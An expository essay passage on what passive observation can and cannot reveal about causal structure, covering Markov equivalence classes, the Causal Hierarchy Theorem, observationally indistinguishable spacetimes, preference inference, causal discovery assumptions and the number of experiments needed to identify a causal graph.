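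*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) counts every class for up to ten variables. Ten variables have about 1.1 × 10^18 classes, with an average of 3.73 graphs in each, and the most common size is one. The average seems to level off at about 3.75 as variables are added. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proves that the expected size of a randomly chosen graph's class stays below a fixed limit, however many variables there are. Around 7% of graphs are alone in their class.

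This result describes graphs picked at random from all graphs, which are usually very dense. About half of all pairs are linked, so in a system of a thousand variables each one has around 500 links, and unshielded colliders are very common. An observer could apparently narrow such a system down to a handful of graphs. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) expect useful real-world causal structures to be sparse, and they show in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the result does not carry over to sparse graphs.

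Jahn and colleagues count the arrows in a causal graph that can be reversed without changing what observation could reveal. An arrow from V to W is reversible if V and W otherwise have the same direct causes. If a graph has 20 reversible arrows that share no ends, reversing any combination of them gives a graph that observation cannot tell apart from the original. The class of such graphs therefore has at least 2^20 members, or about a million. They prove that a typical sparse graph has many reversible arrows that share no ends. If the average number of links per variable stays fixed, the size of the class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

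They also drop the other simplifying assumptions. If the variables can affect each other in loops, the average class is exponentially large even for dense graphs. If there can be unrecorded common causes, it is larger still, with an exponent that grows as the square of the number of variables, and graphs in the same class can even differ in which variables are linked. So the average of 3.75 is correct, but it applies to graphs with no hidden causes, no feedback and arrows between half the pairs of variables.

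### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

A more general result doesn't require the watcher to know anything about hidden causes. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) consider all structural causal models without loops over a fixed, finite set of variables. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost all of these models, complete knowledge at one of Pearl's three levels (seeing, doing and imagining) does not settle everything at the next. In these models, a perfect record of what happens leaves open the effects of some intervention, and perfect knowledge of every experiment still leaves open some question about what would have happened.

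Each model gives a finite list of probabilities, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space. "Almost all" means that the exceptional models take up no volume in this space, just as a line drawn on a square has no area. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being an exception.

The exceptions all concern the step from doing to imagining. For example, in a model where Y always copies X, experiments settle everything. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions. Bareinboim and colleagues show that every model has a rival that gives the same observations but different effects for some intervention. If some variable in the true model affects another, the rival has a single hidden variable that drives everything, like the hidden switch behind the two lamps. If no variable affects any other, the rival contains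 an effect that never shows up in the records.

The second, more surprising kind of rival shows that a watcher can't infer from the absence of a correlation that a treatment has no effect. Suppose that one coin toss decides whether a patient is treated and another decides whether the patient recovers. The treatment does nothing, and all four combinations of treatment and recovery are equally common. In the rival model, a patient is treated only when the two coins match. The patient recovers if the first coin is heads, or if the patient is treated and the coins are tails and heads in that order. This last rule never applies in the records, because patients whose coins don't match aren't treated, so the four combinations are again equally common. But if someone treated everybody, three quarters would recover in the rival model and half in the first.

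Records can also make a drug that is harmful on average look beneficial. In another example from the same work, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, against 40% if no one did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills everyone else. Resistant people usually have a visible symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with that symptom. Someone who knew that the doctors based their prescriptions on the symptom alone could calculate both 25% and 40% from the records, by comparing treated and untreated patients within each symptom group. But the records can't show that the doctors did so. The theorem shows that these numbers can't be calculated from the data alone, but Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general ban on causal inference.

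Observation without assumptions still limits what an experiment could find. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses inequalities that hold in every model, and these apply to the two lamps. Both lamps are lit 40% of the time, and only the left one is lit 10% of the time. In both cases, lighting the left lamp by hand would change nothing, because it is already lit. The left lamp is dark the remaining 50% of the time, and nobody knows whether the right lamp would be lit then if someone lit the left one. So the probability that the right lamp is lit when someone lights the left one, P(Y = 1) under do(X = 1), is between 0.4 and 0.9. More watching makes the estimates of these two bounds more precise but doesn't bring the bounds closer together.

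Ibeling and Icard also prove a version of the hierarchy theorem in which "almost all" does not depend on a way of measuring volume. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, as the data grow, some series of statistical tests becomes certain to accept it when it is true, and wrongly accepts it no more often than some fixed rate when it is false. The models in which experiments settle every question about what would have happened form a set so thin that no part of it is verifiable, even if the reasoner sees the results of every possible experiment and knows the time order of all the variables. The theorem also covers infinitely many variables. They also confirm that there is no model in which passive observation settles every question about the effects of experiments.

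Their topological result is therefore mainly about the limits of experiments. Suppose half the patients in a trial survive, with or without the drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The trial gives the same result in both cases, and so would any larger trial that recorded the same variables. To rule out the second case, a reasoner has to assume something that no test of those variables could confirm.

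### Counting the missing bits

These theorems establish that the records leave something out, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures this by description length, as the number of bits that must be added to a complete description of what a watcher would see in order to state what would happen if someone forced each variable in turn.

The main example can be pictured as a master lamp, a first row of three lamps and a second row of three. A fair coin flip determines whether the master is lit, and every first-row lamp matches it. A second-row lamp is lit if the master and all the first-row lamps wired to it are lit. Each of the 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of first-row and second-row lamps may or may not be wired together, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible wirings.

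All seven lamps go on and off together under any wiring. When the master is lit, the first row is lit, so the second row has everything it needs to light. When the master is dark, every lamp is dark. All 512 wirings therefore have the same observational distribution. If they are all equally likely, a watcher has a 1 in 512 chance of naming the right one, however many observations they make. The watcher lacks nine bits of information, one for each possible wire. Three experiments would supply them, because forcing a first-row lamp to stay dark also keeps the second-row lamps wired to it dark.

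Watching doesn't help much more with easier questions. Suppose the watcher only has to estimate how often a particular second-row lamp would be dark if someone kept a particular first-row lamp dark. The correct answer is either 100% or 50% of the time, and Emadi shows that the average error can't be less than 25 percentage points.

With m lamps in each row, there are n = 2m + 1 variables and m² missing bits, so the gap grows as the square of the number of variables. The gap grows more slowly in a second family, where one lamp follows the coin and each of the others copies one other lamp, forming a tree. All the lamps again go on and off together, and n lamps can form n^(n−1) different trees.

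| Variables | Missing bits, two rows | Missing bits, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 17 |
| 21 | 100 | 88 |
| 101 | 2,500 | 666 |

In systems built from a fixed set of component types and fixed kinds of noise, the gap grows at worst as the square of n. If each variable has at most d direct causes, it grows no faster than n × d × log(en/d) + n log n. Without a fixed set of components, the gap has no limit even in a small system, because a component's response to a combination of inputs that never occurs could be any number.

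The gap shrinks under some assumptions. The lamps are perfectly reliable, so only 2 of the 128 possible combinations of seven lamps ever occur. If each lamp occasionally failed on its own, the failures would serve as natural experiments. A watcher would sometimes see a first-row lamp dark while the master was lit, and could note which second-row lamps went dark with it. Emadi proves that the gap falls to a constant, regardless of the system's size, if every combination sometimes occurs, the sources of noise are independent, and the watcher already knows the causal graph.

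If the watcher doesn't know the graph but can assume that every independence in the data comes from it, the gap is at most about log₂(n!) bits, the number needed to specify the order of the variables. For seven variables this bound is 12.3 bits, which is more than the gap for the seven lamps in rows, though the bound grows more slowly. Hidden common causes make things worse. Emadi constructs systems in which, because of them, even a watcher who knows the graph and sees every combination cannot recover n/2 bits.

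Khanzadeh and colleagues, who trained image classifiers on coloured digits, prove that any learning method's worst-case error about interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the records. If the disagreement is about combinations that never occur, more records of the same kind don't reduce it.

These are all worst cases. Real components fail, and the failures are informative, so a critic could fairly object that nobody's problem looks like Emadi's lamps. But some real systems do prevent their parts from varying independently. For example, a thermostat holds a room at the same temperature whatever the weather, so an observer learns little about what the room would do at 35 degrees.

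### Comparing hospitals

Another proof concerns hospital records, which are closer to everyday data. A laboratory result exists only because a doctor ordered the test, so the records mix the patients' biology with the doctors' habits. Comparing hospitals might separate the two. Habits differ between hospitals but biology presumably doesn't, so a relationship that holds in every hospital ought to be biological.

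Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that comparing records between hospitals can count against a hypothesis but can't establish that the biology is the same. Suppose the biology is the same at two hospitals, but the second has sicker patients. Any risk score leaves out some details, so among patients with equal scores, those at the second hospital are sicker on average and more die. In the paper's worked example the difference is 9.6 percentage points. A rival model in which the biology differs between the hospitals produces exactly the same records. Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove that they share the same biology either, since differences in biology and patients can cancel out.

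The remedies here are mostly passive, since they don't require changing anyone's treatment. Shahin and colleagues show that the question can be answered if some test captures all the physiology that matters for the outcome and every hospital measures it in the same way. If the physiology is just ill or not ill, two imperfect tests are enough, as long as their errors are independent and the hospitals have different proportions of ill patients. But someone has to choose to measure the right thing, which a reasoner who receives a finished archive can't do.

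### Universes that look the same from inside

In general relativity, a spacetime is the complete history of a possible universe together with its geometry. Because nothing travels faster than light, an observer can have received signals from only part of it, which physicists call the observer's past. The philosopher of physics David Malament argued in *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times* (1977) that this part almost never determines what the whole is like, and J. B. Manchak gave a general proof in *Can We Know the Global Structure of Spacetime?* (2009).

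According to Manchak's theorem, nearly every spacetime has a counterpart with a different overall structure in which each observer's past has an exact duplicate. The counterpart also satisfies every local law that the original does, such as Einstein's equations. The only exceptions are spacetimes in which some observer's past includes the whole spacetime, which requires a form of time travel.

The proof builds the counterpart by cutting and pasting. It starts with a list of observers whose pasts together cover the whole universe, and makes one copy of the universe for each observer. In each copy, it leaves that observer's past intact but cuts slits in the region outside it, then joins the copy to the next along the slits. The result is one connected universe. Any small region of it is just like a small region of the original, so no local measurement can reveal the difference. But the state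 of the original universe at one moment may fix everything that happens before and after, which isn't true of the counterpart, because new influences could enter from the edges of the slits.

In *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!* (2021), Enrico Cinti and Vincenzo Fano argue that these patchwork universes are not serious rivals because universes made by cutting and pasting are not physically reasonable. A Solomonoff predictor would probably also give them lower starting odds, since specifying where the slits go takes extra bits. That is a good reason to bet against them, but the bet rests entirely on the starting odds, and no observation will ever change it.

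Unlike the proofs about causal graphs, this one applies equally to experimenters, because they too receive signals only from their own past, and no apparatus can retrieve results from beyond it. This limit hardly matters for most practical purposes, since the rival universes have the same local laws and engineering depends only on those.

### What people want

Behaviour is another kind of evidence that can fit several explanations. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann start from a policy π, a list of what a person would do in every situation. They try to explain it with a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

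Perfectly rational people would reveal a good deal about their wants through their choices. But people make mistakes, so the planner is also unknown, and then many explanations fit. Take someone who always chooses cake over fruit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses what has the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses what has the lowest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

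Someone who wanted to help this person would bring cake if the first explanation were true, fruit if the second were, and nothing if the third were. The same three explanations fit any policy, however complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation, measured by description length, doesn't solve this problem. Given any planner and reward that fit, a short program can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward, so the policy is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest explanation. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. Each of the three is therefore within a fixed number of bits of the shortest explanation, no matter how complicated the person is. The right explanation can be only slightly simpler than these three,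 and the choice of programming language can easily remove that advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the right explanation is probably longer than the three trivial ones, because it contains extra information about which of the person's actions are mistakes.

In a 2019 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this argument proves too much. The history of the universe can also be split in trivial ways into laws and starting conditions, for instance by calling the entire history one law, yet scientists seem to find a sensible split. The analogy is good, and it casts doubt on the informal part of the argument. It weakens the proof less, because an engineer can use either of two splits of physics that give the same history, while a helper has to choose between two splits of a person's behaviour if one recommends cake and the other fruit.

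Other researchers have shown that behaviour can reveal rewards if the observer sees the person in more than one environment. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) showed this for an agent that always chooses perfectly, when the observer can choose the environments. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that chooses better actions more often but with some randomness. In a single environment, every reward function of the following form explains the behaviour perfectly:

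R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that may follow)

Here π(a | s) is how often the agent takes action a in situation s, λ measures how random its choices are, and γ is the weight it gives to a reward that comes one step later. The function v can be anything, so there are infinitely many solutions. A commuter who takes the tram every day may enjoy trams or may just want to get where the tram goes. If the tram is rerouted and the commuter stays on it, the second explanation becomes less likely. Similarly, a second environment, in which the same actions lead to different places, gives a second equation for the same R. If the environments differ enough, the two equations determine R except for an added constant.

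This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method assumes that the planner is known. Replacing λ with −λ and v with −v in the formula gives −R. An agent that wants the exact opposite, and tends to choose what it wants least, would behave identically in every environment. We reject this explanation for commuters because of what we believe about how people's choices relate to their wants, and that belief doesn't come from the records of their journeys.

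As with the shape of the universe, ordinary experiments don't help, because the policy π already covers every situation an experimenter could put the person in. Examining the brain would provide new evidence, and might well show that no part of it works like the third planner in the table. But someone would still have to decide which parts count as wants and which count as the machinery for pursuing them.

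### Which premises a superintelligence could escape

All these proofs apply to a perfect reasoner with unlimited data, so a superintelligence could separate the hypotheses through passive observation only if one of the premises didn't hold for it.

| Result | Premise about the world | What could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent causal graphs | The equations leave no trace of direction in the data | Knowing the order in time, if there are no hidden causes |
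| Emadi's lamps | The lamps never fail separately | Seeing the wiring diagram |
| Hospital records | Doctors choose whom to test | A suitable test given to everyone |
| Indistinguishable spacetimes | Nothing travels faster than light | No evidence at all, only a preference among theories |
| Wants and behaviour | Different wants can produce the same actions | A standard for what counts as a mistake |

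Background knowledge could make a large difference in the first three rows. The 1 in 512 chance assumes that every wiring is equally likely. A superintelligence that had read thousands of wiring manuals might know that electricians nearly always connect each lamp to the one directly above it. If it correctly gave that wiring a probability of one half, it would name the correct wiring half the time. All of the improvement would come from the manuals rather than from watching, and the manuals' writers knew what wires do because people had connected and disconnected them.

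A watcher could also settle the question of the lamps by recording more variables, such as the wiring. But the Causal Hierarchy Theorem then applies to the larger set, and some intervention on that set has an effect that the new records don't determine. However many variables the watcher adds, the records will never determine the effect of every intervention.

This limit matters less than it might seem, because the theorem guarantees only that some causal question remains open, and it may be one that nobody cares about. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can rely on the correlation between clouds and rain without knowing which causes which. A superintelligence that wanted to forecast the weather, or to advise people who went on behaving as they always had, could do much of its work from observed correlations alone.

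These proofs would limit a superintelligence when it wanted to do something new. A drug that no one has taken creates a combination of circumstances missing from every medical record, just as a dark first-row lamp beside a lit master is missing from the record of the seven lamps. Those medical records therefore can't settle what the drug will do. The superintelligence would have to predict the effect from what it knew about molecules and cells, which came from other people's experiments on those parts, and assume that the parts behave the same way in the new combination.

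## Assumptions that let observation settle more

The proofs in the previous section mostly concern an observer who assumes very little. An observer who assumes more can often infer from records alone which of two variables causes the other, provided the assumptions are true. These assumptions differ considerably in how plausible they are and how much data they need.

### Searching for colliders

The oldest methods rely on faithfulness, the assumption from the previous section that no independence in the data comes from effects that happen to cancel. For example, an old building's daily log might record whether it rained, whether a pipe burst and whether the floor was wet. It rains on 20% of days, a pipe bursts on 10% of days whatever the weather, and either one wets the floor. A program that sees only this log can work out which of the three cause which, if it can also assume there are no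 hidden causes.

The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the links that the data don't support. In an example with rain, burst pipes and a wet floor, pipes burst on 10% of both rainy and dry days, so the algorithm removes the link between rain and burst pipes. It keeps the other two links because wet floors are associated with rain even on days without a burst pipe, and with burst pipes even on days without rain. Although rain and burst pipes are unrelated overall, it rained on 71% of the days with a wet floor, but on only 20% of those that also had a burst pipe. This is the pattern of a collider, a variable that two others both cause, so both arrows point at the wet floor.

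Finding one collider can help determine the direction of other arrows. Suppose a fourth column records whether anyone slipped, which depends on whether the floor is wet but not on why. Rain and slipping are correlated overall, but not among days when the floor is wet, or among days when it is dry. So the floor is not a collider between rain and slipping. Since the arrow from rain already points to the floor, the arrow between the floor and slipping must point to slipping.

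The same pattern rules out a hidden cause of both wet floors and slipping. If there were one, rain would be related to that cause among days with a wet floor, as with the faults in the mechanic's cars, and so rain would also be related to slipping on those days. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) uses a graph of this shape as its standard case. In the paper's linear version, the correlation between the last two variables equals the effect of changing one on the other, so someone who only observes could learn how many falls mopping would prevent.

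### Effects that nearly cancel

Faithfulness can fail with only three variables. Suppose that, in suitable units, exercise raises appetite by 0.8, appetite raises weight by 0.5, and exercise directly lowers weight by 0.4. The two effects of exercise on weight cancel (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0), so exercise and weight are uncorrelated. A program that assumes faithfulness removes the link between them and treats appetite as a collider, a common effect of exercise and weight. It therefore reports that weight affects appetite, when in fact appetite affects weight.

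The usual defence is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, with probability zero if the strengths of the arrows came from any smooth distribution. This is less convincing for systems that regulate themselves, such as a thermostat, which works by cancelling the weather's effect on the room. Near-cancellation is also a problem, and it isn't rare. If exercise directly lowered weight by 0.39 instead of 0.4, its correlation with weight would be about 0.009, which would reach twice its standard error only with records of around 50,000 people.

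James Robins and colleagues generalized this in 2003. As Zhang and Spirtes explain it, these algorithms converge on the right answer as the sample grows, whatever the true graph. But if the watcher doesn't know the time order of the variables, or can't rule out hidden causes, no sample size guarantees an error rate below a chosen limit. For any sample size, some arrow strengths are so close to cancelling that the algorithm will probably go wrong, and the watcher can't tell in advance whether the true strengths are among them.

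Zhang and Spirtes reply with a stronger assumption, that every correlation the graph allows to be nonzero is larger than some threshold. This includes correlations among cases with the same values of other variables. Under this assumption, error bounds are possible again, even with hidden causes. Zhang and Spirtes also point out that, for any smooth distribution of strengths, a low enough threshold makes the excluded share of possibilities as small as one likes.

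However, the threshold has to be very low. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) generated random linear models with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and drew the strength of each link uniformly from −1 to 1. They counted the models in which at least one of these correlations fell below the threshold. The sample sizes in the table are based on the rule of thumb that a sample of n can detect correlations down to about 1/√n.

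| Threshold | Rough sample size needed | Models that violate the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 70% |

Increasing the data a hundredfold, from ten thousand records to a million, therefore helps with only about a fifth of the models. The assumption is even harder to satisfy when one variable affects another through parallel routes. Uhler and colleagues prove that with eight parallel intermediates, more than 99.9% of the possible arrow strengths violate the assumption at a threshold of 0.01. Excluding weak arrows helps in sparse graphs but hardly at all in dense ones.

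These figures overstate the damage in one respect. Ten variables have up to 11,520 such correlations, and a model counts as a violation if a single one is too small, even though the program might still get most arrows right. The algorithms need only some of these correlations, but Uhler and colleagues found that counting just those lowers the share of violations only slightly. A program can also give no answer when the correlations it relies on are weak. Zhang and Spirtes show that this restores the guarantee under a milder assumption, that small correlations mean small effects, as long as there are no hidden causes, but the program then answers less often. In the three-variable example, a watcher who knew that exercise came first, then appetite, then weight would avoid this difficulty, because testing each arrow directly would be enough.

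*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) replaces faithfulness with the weaker assumption that intervening on a variable noticeably shifts everything downstream of it. This assumption allows for hidden causes, but a passive observer can't use it because it requires interventions.

### The shape of the noise

Two variables alone can't form a collider. Suppose a casino's records have only two columns, one for the number on a first die and another for the total of two dice. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that it can still be possible to identify which variable causes the other if the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise, unless both the cause and the noise are Gaussian (follow the bell curve). The dice meet these conditions because the total is the first die plus the second, which acts as the noise, and neither die's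 rolls are Gaussian.

The method fits a line in each direction and examines the errors, or residuals. The best prediction of the total is the first die plus 3.5. The residuals run from −2.5 to 2.5 whatever the first die shows, because they come from the second die. In the other direction, the best prediction of the first die is half the total. If the total is 12, the first die must be a six, so the residual is zero. If the total is 7, the first die could be anything from one to six, so the residual runs from −2.5 to 2.5. The residuals are independent of the input only in the first direction, so the method picks that direction.

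If each die is replaced with a Gaussian number that has mean 0 and variance 1, the best backward prediction is still half the total, and the residual is still half the difference between the two numbers. But the sum and difference of two such numbers are independent, so the residual is now independent of the total. A model in which the total comes first, with variance 2, and the first number is half the total plus noise of variance ½, therefore fits perfectly. Taking sums and differences rotates a plot of one number against the other by 45 degrees, which changes the square formed by two dice but leaves the round cloud formed by two Gaussian numbers the same.

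The same thing happens for any linear Gaussian model. If Y = αX + noise, Mooij and colleagues give the slope of the equally good reverse model as

β = α × Var(X) ÷ (α² × Var(X) + Var(noise))

where Var stands for variance. This is a practical problem, because quantities that add up many small influences tend to be nearly Gaussian. If each die were replaced by the sum of ten dice, the pattern in the residuals would survive, but a watcher would need roughly a hundred times as many records to see it.

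Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2008 that nonlinear relationships can also reveal the direction of causation. Their additive noise models assume that the effect is some function of the cause plus noise, and the direction is then nearly always identifiable, even if the noise is Gaussian. For example, if Y is X² plus noise, a large Y means that X is either far above zero or far below it, so X can't be described as a function of Y plus noise with the same scatter everywhere.

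These assumptions help a lot when there are many variables. If ten variables are all linked and everything is linear and Gaussian, all 3,628,800 possible orderings fit the data, so the observer needs about 22 more bits of information to identify the right one. Non-Gaussian noise can provide that information. So can Gaussian noise with the same variance for every variable, as Emadi notes, but that condition depends on the units, and converting one variable from metres to feet can break it.

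None of this contradicts the proofs about observational equivalence. A machine could draw the total first, with probabilities from 1/36 for a total of 2 up to 6/36 for a total of 7, and then draw the first die's value with equal probability from those the total allows. Its records would look exactly like the casino's. Mooij and colleagues show that a reverse model of this kind exists quite generally if the noise doesn't have to be additive, and they describe the preference for the direction with additive noise as an empirical assumption.

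These methods also assume that there is no hidden common cause, and are not claimed to distinguish direct causation from the effect of one. That limits their use in medicine and economics, where people often already know which way causation could run and need to rule out a hidden common cause.

### The shorter description

The machine that picks totals seems contrived, and description length can make that precise. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) replaces statistical independence with a definition based on description length, in which two objects are independent if describing them together takes no fewer bits than describing them separately. The algorithmic Markov condition states that once you know an object's direct causes, no other object except its effects can shorten its description. This applies even to single objects. If two essays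 share a long and unusual passage, one writer probably copied the other or both copied a third.

This condition alone doesn't reveal direction. According to *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021), it leads only to an equivalence class, because describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y, up to a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add a second postulate: the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect contain no information about each other. It follows that, up to a constant,

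K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect))

where K is the description length. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) states the resulting rule in the same form: choose the direction with the lower total.

Their main example has a switch with two settings and a meter. The switch moves the reading up or down by λ from a midpoint μ, and Gaussian noise adds a spread of σ. In the true direction, from switch to meter, a coin toss describes the switch and a rule containing μ, λ and σ describes the reading. In the reverse direction, the readings have a distribution with two peaks, described by μ, λ and σ, and the chance of each switch setting given the reading follows an S-shaped curve, described by μ and λ/σ². Because both parts of the reverse description depend on the same numbers, changing the curve without changing the distribution of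 readings would produce a record that no longer consisted of two Gaussian clusters. The reverse account therefore requires a fine adjustment between the two parts that nothing explains.

A reasoner with unlimited computation could find shared information that no ordinary statistical test detects, such as the link between an encrypted document and its original. It might also spot hidden common causes. If neither causal direction splits the description into two independent parts, Janzing and Schölkopf reject both directions and suspect a hidden cause or a biased selection of data.

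But computation can't identify the causal direction when both directions have equally long descriptions. For the two lamps, each description consists of a coin toss and a copying rule with a 20% error rate, so the lengths are the same. For the dice, the difference in length is small enough to depend on the choice of programming language. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that even with complicated mechanisms, describing the wrong direction takes at most about twice as many bits as describing the right one.

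A difference of 1,000 bits, which would still look decisive, arises only if one has to describe the two halves separately. A short program can compute the reverse model from the true one by Bayes' theorem, so as whole hypotheses the two differ by at most a fixed number of bits, much like the explanations of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann compared. Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't supply the postulate by itself, and the reasoner has to assume that causes and mechanisms are set separately. Sometimes they aren't. For example, evolution has matched the sensitivity of animals' eyes to the light where they live, so the mechanism contains information about its input.

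Like Solomonoff induction, the rule is also uncomputable. Janzing and Schölkopf treat it as an ideal and look for computable substitutes.

### When the world changes one thing

If causes and mechanisms are separate, a change in the cause should leave the mechanism unchanged. An observer can use this without measuring any descriptions. Suppose the left lamp causes the right one to light, and the left lamp is lit half the time in spring but 80% of the time in summer.

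| | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Right lamp lit, when the left one is lit | 80% | 80% |
| Left lamp lit, when the right one is lit | 80% | 94% |

The first row stays the same and the second doesn't, which suggests that the left lamp is the cause. If the right lamp were the cause, both its own coin and the copying rule would have had to change by exactly the amounts that keep the first row at 80%. So two sets of passive records can show which lamp is the cause when one set can't, even where all the methods above fail.

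They don't rule out the hidden switch, because summer may have changed the coin behind the switch. A burnt-out left bulb would help, because the right lamp would then be lit 20% of the time if the left lamp controlled it and 50% of the time if not. But the watcher has to know that only the bulb failed, since a power cut would darken both lamps and suggest a connection that might not exist.

Inherited genes are useful because biologists often know where they act. For each gene, a child receives one of each parent's two copies, more or less at random. Some people carry a variant that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. Suppose carriers drink 10 grams less alcohol a day than other people, on average, and their blood pressure is 2 points lower. If the variant affects blood pressure only through drinking, then

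effect of one gram = difference in blood pressure ÷ difference in drinking = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 points

A direct comparison of heavy and light drinkers might give 0.5 points a gram, because heavy drinkers also smoke more. Smoking doesn't distort the genetic comparison in this way, since a person's habits don't affect which copy of the gene they inherited.

Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. It has to change the supposed cause, share no causes with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Records can show that carriers drink less, but the other two conditions take more judgement. If the variant is more common in a region with a different diet, the comparison mixes the effects of the variant with those of diet. Comparing siblings mostly solves this problem, since they have the same parents.

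A second route from gene to outcome is harder to rule out. If the variant also lowered blood pressure by 1 point in some other way, the true effect of alcohol would be 0.1 points a gram instead of 0.2. Researchers can look for such routes in places where women hardly drink. If female carriers there have lower blood pressure than female non-carriers, the variant must affect blood pressure in some way besides discouraging drinking.

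The division also assumes that each gram of alcohol has the same effect on everyone. If it doesn't, the result is at best an average that gives more weight to people whose drinking the variant changes most. The result also describes the effect of a lifetime of lighter drinking, which may differ from the effect of giving up at 60.

A superintelligence with access to enough records could search for natural experiments much faster than people and check each one against everything known about biology. But there may be no genetic variant with the same effect as a particular new drug, and an instrument for alcohol consumption doesn't help estimate the effects of sleep.

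### Testing the methods on real pairs

Researchers have tested the two-variable methods on pairs whose causal direction is already known, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. *Score-based Causal Learning in Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports that its method got 7 of 8 pairs right in an early set, but only 66% of the 81 pairs in a later set. On a subset of the later pairs, six methods scored between 58% and 75%.

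Mooij and colleagues later collected 100 pairs from 37 datasets. The original additive noise method was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods of this type scored up to 85% on some simulated data, even though the simulations broke some of their assumptions. Another family of methods, which had scored around 80% in earlier work, did less well on the larger collection. Two of its original versions did no better than chance when the researchers added noise a billionth the size of the variables' spread.

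Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, so some were likely to do well by luck. They estimated that a score of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be statistically significant. Their collection was equivalent to only 37 independent pairs, because many pairs came from the same datasets. The results therefore give some evidence that the shape of real data reflects what causes what, but little basis for acting on a method's verdict. A verdict from a method that is right 63% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 63 to 37, or about 0.8 bits, compared with about 5.6 bits from lighting the left lamp by hand 20 times.

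Telling which of two variables is the cause is hard only because the methods don't use the variables' names. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013), which tested 86 pairs, calls it obvious that altitude is the cause and temperature the effect. Mooij and colleagues used such background knowledge to decide which answers were correct.

A language model given the words "altitude" and "temperature" but no measurements can answer in the same way. A high score would reflect broad knowledge of the world and perhaps memorized answers, which have been online for more than a decade. Emadi describes language models' results on causal benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 as uneven, though these results are now old. Some benchmarks also supply the causal graph or a story about the causes, which a passive observer of the data would not have.

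Some of what a language model knows about variables named "altitude" and "temperature" comes from people who carried thermometers up mountains, changing the altitude and observing how the temperature changed. It would learn little from the names of two newly discovered proteins that nobody has written about, so it would have to rely on the measurements like any other method.

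## Which experiments separate rival accounts, and how many are needed

Records and background knowledge often leave several causal graphs possible, and choosing between them then requires experiments. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) calculated how many experiments are enough to find the right graph in the worst case. Each experiment randomizes one or more variables, setting their values by chance, and records the others. The calculation assumes no hidden causes, no feedback loops, no biased selection of cases, and enough data in each experiment to reveal every independence.

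An experimenter who can randomize only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments for N variables (when N is above two), so eight variables take seven. If the experimenter can randomize many at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary, which comes to four for eight variables.

### Why randomizing several variables together helps

For any two variables A and B, randomizing A alone shows whether A affects B. If B doesn't respond, either B affects A or there is no link between them, and a run that randomizes neither can distinguish these cases. Randomizing both at once reveals nothing about the link between them, because it overrides any effect that either has on the other.

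Eight variables form 28 pairs, and randomizing one variable tests the direction of only the seven that include it. If every variable is linked to every other and the experimenter randomizes neither A nor B, the results may never show which of the two comes first. The experimenter therefore has to randomize all the variables but one.

Randomizing four of the eight variables tests 4 × 4 = 16 pairs at once. An experimenter can cover all 28 pairs by numbering the variables from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111. Each of the first three runs uses a different digit position and randomizes the variables that have a 1 there.

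| Run | Variables to randomize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | none |

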